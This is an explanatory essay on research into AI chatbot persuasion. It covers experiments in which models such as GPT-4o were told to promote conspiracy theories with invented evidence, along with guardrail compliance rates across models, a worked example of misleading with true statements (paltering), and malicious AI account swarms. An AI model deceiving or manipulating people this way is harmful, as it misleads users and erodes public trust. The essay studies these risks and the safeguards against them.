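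*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which Rand did not co-author, tests whether people learn from experience which chatbot to distrust. In one of its experiments, people discussed four reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On a fifth question, it tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident about. When people had been shown the right answer after each earlier conversation, the assistant that had been right succeeded 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21%. Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory get no such feedback, and without it the figures in the experiment were 38% and 48%, which do not differ significantly.

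### Truth helps people who are already sure of it

Choosing undecided participants made the comparison fair, but it may also have excluded the people on whom truth has the most effect. The experiments by Jones and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Their participants answered questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. An AI assistant then argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, which could be true or false. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 and the fourth used GPT-5.

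Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the participant. The assistant won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. Truth's advantage depended almost entirely on how confident people had been, on a scale from 0 (completely unsure) to 100%. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%.

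The advantage came from people who were right to begin with, because confidence protected true beliefs much more than false ones. As these people's confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's estimated chance of talking them into the wrong answer fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence reduced the assistant's estimated chance of correcting them only from 83% to 77%.

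This helps explain the bunking results. A belief score of 75 is halfway between "uncertain" and "definitely true", or roughly 50% confidence on the scale that Jones and colleagues used. Everyone in the bunking experiments was therefore in the range where Jones and colleagues estimate that truth has almost no advantage. People who are sure that a theory is false might resist bunking much better, though nobody has yet run the experiment on them. The 2024 experiments had already shown that people who are fairly sure a theory is true can be persuaded to believe it less. If firm sceptics do resist bunking better, truth would have an advantage in the population as a whole that experiments on undecided people cannot detect.

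The comparison is limited because few people have strong feelings about billiard balls and the analysis of confidence was exploratory. The advantage may also have less to do with truth than it appears, because the true answer in these experiments was always the one the model would have given if asked, and models may just argue better for what they are already inclined to say. If so, a developer could remove the advantage by training a model to favour a falsehood. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer, but almost never when defending a right one. Excluding the conversations in which it conceded weakened the overall advantage to just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence remained.

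Truth's advantage may also shrink as persuaders improve. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference in this advantage between humans and AI was not statistically significant, but Jones and colleagues point out that a stronger debater may be able to make any case sound convincing. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models in the fourth bunking experiment, so the advantage may already have changed.

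The 2024 experiments showed that the effects of debunking last at least two months, but there is no comparable figure for bunking because the researchers corrected the false claims within minutes. This gap is harder to fill, since researchers can hardly leave participants misinformed for months. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth might have an advantage in producing lasting changes of belief, and say that this needs more research.

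### What became of Rand's hope

In 2024, Rand told Hendrix he hoped that truth would be easier to argue for than falsehood. In his own experiments, however, arguing for the truth gave the model no consistent advantage in how far it moved undecided people's beliefs on average. There is still a narrower hope that debunking is better at producing big changes in belief and at changing what people post.

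Rand's public statements reflect part of this. In February, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discussed the finding that AI persuades by presenting factual claims, which need not be true to work, on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. In May, Rand told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are "particularly vulnerable to evidence", because most of them are highly implausible and the truth makes more sense once people hear it. This is a reasonable explanation of why debunking works, but it fits poorly with Studies 1 and 2, in which people who heard invented or misleading evidence found the implausible version just as persuasive.

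Whoever deploys an LLM can also instruct it to be accurate, as the July title suggests. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade only with accurate claims, bunking lost much of its effect but debunking did not. Developers may therefore have to build an advantage for truth into a model.

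## 2024 to 2026: the safeguards Rand calls for

Rand at first warned about AI persuasion but proposed hardly any remedies. In the 2024 *Science* paper, Costello and colleagues called for responsible use of persuasive AI and stressed the need to minimize opportunities for irresponsible use, but did not say who should do this or how. They suggested disclosing a chatbot's prompt and labelling its sources, but only as ways to get more conspiracy believers to talk to it. Rand later made disclosure his main policy proposal.

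In 2026 the journal issued an expression of concern about the *Science* paper. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had reported that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They said a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating those results when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, though some of the exact figures may change.

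In the May 2024 discussion that Hendrix moderated, one question was whether LLMs used for moderation might become censors. Rand replied that this problem goes far beyond LLMs, because someone always has to decide what to moderate. In the summer of 2023, he and his colleagues had asked a representative sample of Americans whose moderation decisions would seem legitimate even to people who disagreed with them. People across the political spectrum ranked domain experts and fact-checkers first and AI well behind. Groups of laypeople ranked in between if they could reason fairly well and discuss the case. This is awkward for any safeguard that lets a model judge what is true, including the first one Rand and his co-authors tested.

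### Telling the model to be accurate

That safeguard was a truth constraint. In the first two bunking experiments, Costello and colleagues had allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the third, with 818 participants, they instead told the standard model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the constraint. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier 12.9.

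An AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of GPT-4o's bunking claims as clearly false, down from 22.8%, so the model was evidently able to leave out most of its false claims. The share for debunking hardly changed because it started below 5%.

In 14.8% of the bunking conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, which pulled down the average for the whole group. Costello and colleagues attribute the success of the truth constraint largely to these refusals, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was roughly 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier effect. A little over half of the reduction would therefore have happened without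 any refusals.

Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory. They also recruited a new group of participants, who were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. Comparing bunking with debunking within the third experiment is sounder than comparing across the two experiments, because the researchers randomly assigned its participants to bunking or debunking.

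A more serious limit is that the constraint is only a few lines in the system prompt, and whoever writes the prompt can leave them out. It would help a company that wants an honest chatbot, but a propagandist would not use it. Costello and colleagues accept this and call the experiment a proof of concept.

The instruction also works only if the model has the facts. Rand pointed out in 2024 that an LLM will not have information about false claims on current events, and said a master's student working with him was pairing an LLM with a database of up-to-date fact-checks.

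### True statements that mislead

Bunking still had some effect under the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

Suppose someone instructs a chatbot to argue that a town's water company is hiding contamination. The chatbot writes that the company dropped its testing laboratory in March, that the local hospital saw twice as many stomach complaints in April, and that the company refused to give a journalist an interview. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out that the old laboratory had gone out of business, that a stomach virus was spreading through the whole region, and that the new laboratory found nothing wrong with the water.

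A fact-checker would have to approve each statement, because none states the false conclusion. The reader infers it from how the chatbot combines them. Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (the accuracy of each claim) and global truth (the accuracy of the conclusion).

Their data suggest that bunking did not depend much on false claims. In the second experiment, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the bunking conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised it by only 5.1. The truth constraint may therefore have done more than remove falsehoods, perhaps by making the model more cautious or more likely to mention the other side. This is a guess based on the researchers' after-the-fact analysis of about 100 conversations per experiment.

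To catch paltering, an accuracy standard would have to cover whole arguments, including what they omit. That is manageable for the water company, where the missing facts settle the question, but much harder for an election, where people disagree about which facts a fair argument has to include.

### Guardrails built into the model

A developer can also train a model to resist system prompts that tell it to mislead people. In the fourth bunking experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence and kept each developer's default safety settings.

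| Model | Tried to promote the theory when instructed to | Clearly false claims when bunking | Change in belief after bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it and refused outright in another 15.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro but was at least as persuasive.

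GPT-5.2's resistance is better evidence for guardrails than the truth constraint is, because the model resisted even though its instructions invited it to lie. Costello and colleagues had reported in January that OpenAI's guardrails did little to stop GPT-4o from bunking. The newer result shows that a leading commercial model can largely resist, but it doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

A model that overrules its instructions also has a drawback, because it could talk people out of a suspicion that later proves correct. GPT-5.2 was usually right to argue against the participants' theories, since an AI fact-check rated 91% of them false and only 2% true. But OpenAI in effect decides, for everyone who uses the model, which claims it will argue for. Rand raised this problem of legitimacy in 2024.

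Guardrails also vary by topic and by version. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from FAR.AI with Rand among its 11 authors, tested whether models would try to persuade people on topics ranging from harmless ones to terrorism. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on the plainly harmful topics, but they refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI.

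Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous major version, had complied with 35%. Compliance rose even though FAR.AI's *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* had reported in August 2025 that the researchers told Google about the problem and that Google quickly began working on it for future models. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance also depended on how much it was set to reason before answering, at about 90% on the low setting and 25% on the high one.

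Kowal and colleagues want developers to run this kind of test before they release a model. This proposal is the most ready to use of those Rand has backed, because the test exists and its code is public. The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, since researchers cannot ethically check whether the model would succeed in recruiting real people for terrorism.

### Correcting people afterwards

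Another possible safeguard is to correct false beliefs after the fact. In the bunking experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-4o received the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below its level before the bunking. The participant whose belief in chemtrails had risen from 49 to 99 finished at 10.

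These effects are large, but the conditions were ideal for correction. It came within minutes, from researchers who had arranged the deception and knew what each person had heard. A voter misled by a chatbot may never find out, and perhaps nobody else will have the transcript. Paltering may also be harder to correct, because it leaves few false claims to rebut. Part of the fall below the starting level may reflect people's annoyance at learning they had been deceived.

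### Disclosing who instructs the chatbot

Rand's own policy proposal is transparency. He set it out in two interviews, *David Rand on how AI shapes our choices*, on Cornell's Research Matters podcast soon after the December 2025 papers, and *The Persuasion Machine*, on Lawfare's Scaling Laws in 2026. He would like people to know who is responsible for a chatbot, who told it what to do and, ideally, what the exact instructions were. He would also like campaign chatbots to carry a "paid for by" label, as political advertisements do. He does not think it helps much to tell people that they are talking to an AI, which fits his finding that the label made no difference to debunking.

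On *Scaling Laws*, Rand said that the biggest systemic threat comes from the leading general-purpose models, because so many people ask them for information and advice. He thinks that information is very good at present and does not want people to stop using LLMs. But in his view, its quality depends on the whim of a few executives. He said that if OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted people to think differently about some issue, it would be trivial to bias the models' answers.

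Some evidence suggests this would be harder than it sounds. Rand's example is Elon Musk, who disliked being contradicted by Grok and had it changed. Yet in a working paper that Rand described on the same podcast, the versions of Grok 3 and Grok 4 available to developers agreed with professional fact-checkers as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, though the comparison covered only 100 tweets. Velez and colleagues also found that eight weeks of hidden instructions barely moved people's views, but their assistant mostly had to wait for the subject to come up. Rand is worried about people who ask a chatbot about the issue directly and might get a long, one-sided answer.

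One of the podcast's hosts apparently suggested requiring companies to publish system prompts. Rand said the requirement should also cover training data, because a model trained on biased material can mislead people even if its prompt tells it to be accurate. He suggested that OpenAI could add a feature showing users a chatbot's prompt and any training it had received beyond the base model. He assumed the company would not reveal how it had trained the base model. Users would therefore not see whether an executive had slanted the model at that stage, which is the kind of manipulation that worries Rand most.

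Rand and his colleagues tested whether disclosure works in two unpublished experiments, with mixed results. In one, they reminded people that an AI can be instructed to take one side, and the AI became about half as persuasive on housing policy. In the other, they told Democrats that a debunking chatbot had learned from Republican politicians, Fox and Breitbart, and told Republicans that it had learned from equivalent Democratic sources. People thought the chatbot was more biased, but it changed their beliefs just as much.

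Rand's explanation is that the source matters when people are unsure about the content, and matters less when the content is compelling. If so, disclosure would help more with contested policies than with conspiracy theories, where a bunking chatbot's invented evidence can also seem compelling. The reminder about housing policy was general, so it might have made people just as suspicious of an honest chatbot. Disclosing a chatbot's actual instructions should let people tell honest chatbots from dishonest ones, but neither experiment tested that.

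### Swarms of fake accounts

Transparency rules do little to stop people who hide their use of AI. On *Scaling Laws*, Rand said that LLMs make it fairly trivial to run thousands of realistic social media accounts that form relationships with people and later try to persuade them. These accounts are a much larger-scale version of the lonely stranger he described in 2024. He now assumes by default that a stranger online is not a real person.

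Rand and 21 co-authors published an article on this threat in *Science* in early 2026. Its preprint, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a majority view. This differs from the persuasion in Rand's experiments because people would be responding more to what others seem to think than to evidence.

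The article proposes that platforms continuously look for accounts whose coordination is statistically suspicious, and open their detection systems to public audits. Detection would focus on who is posting and whether they act independently, so no central authority would have to decide what is true. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do this voluntarily, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest enforcing the rules by barring noncompliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They also propose standardized tests of how persuasive new models are, stronger proof that accounts belong to real people, and an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, NGOs and international institutions that would publish verified reports of incidents.

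Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can train swarms to look like genuine grassroots movements, that governments can turn badly designed rules against platforms they dislike, and that identity checks can endanger dissidents who need anonymity. They test none of their proposals, and much of the threat is still a projection. Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, the best-known earlier case, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and about 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run campaigns.

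The article urges particular caution about using AI accounts to argue back. It calls for clear labels, independent oversight and intervention only where someone has verified manipulation. On *Research Matters*, Rand described experiments in which his team's bots automatically find people who post conspiracy theories and reply with a debunking. A research project is very different from a government propaganda tool, but the article's conditions would also be a reasonable test for such bots if anyone wanted to run them permanently.

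### Who would set the standard

The July bunking paper ends with a call for "thoughtful, evidence-based policy oversight". Costello and colleagues do not say which body would provide it, how it would define accuracy, how many errors it would tolerate or who would inspect the models. Rand also does not specify in his transparency proposal whether disclosure should be a legal duty or who would check that a published prompt is the one in use.

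His 2023 poll suggests that the public would most readily accept experts and fact-checkers as judges, but humans could not check everything that chatbots write. In the first three bunking experiments alone, Costello and colleagues used an AI model to check 95,707 claims. Any accuracy standard for widely used chatbots would probably also require AI checkers, even though poll respondents considered AI the least legitimate judge. As a compromise, AI could do most of the checking while human experts set the rules and review samples of its verdicts, much as Rand and his co-authors did when they compared their AI fact-checker with professionals.
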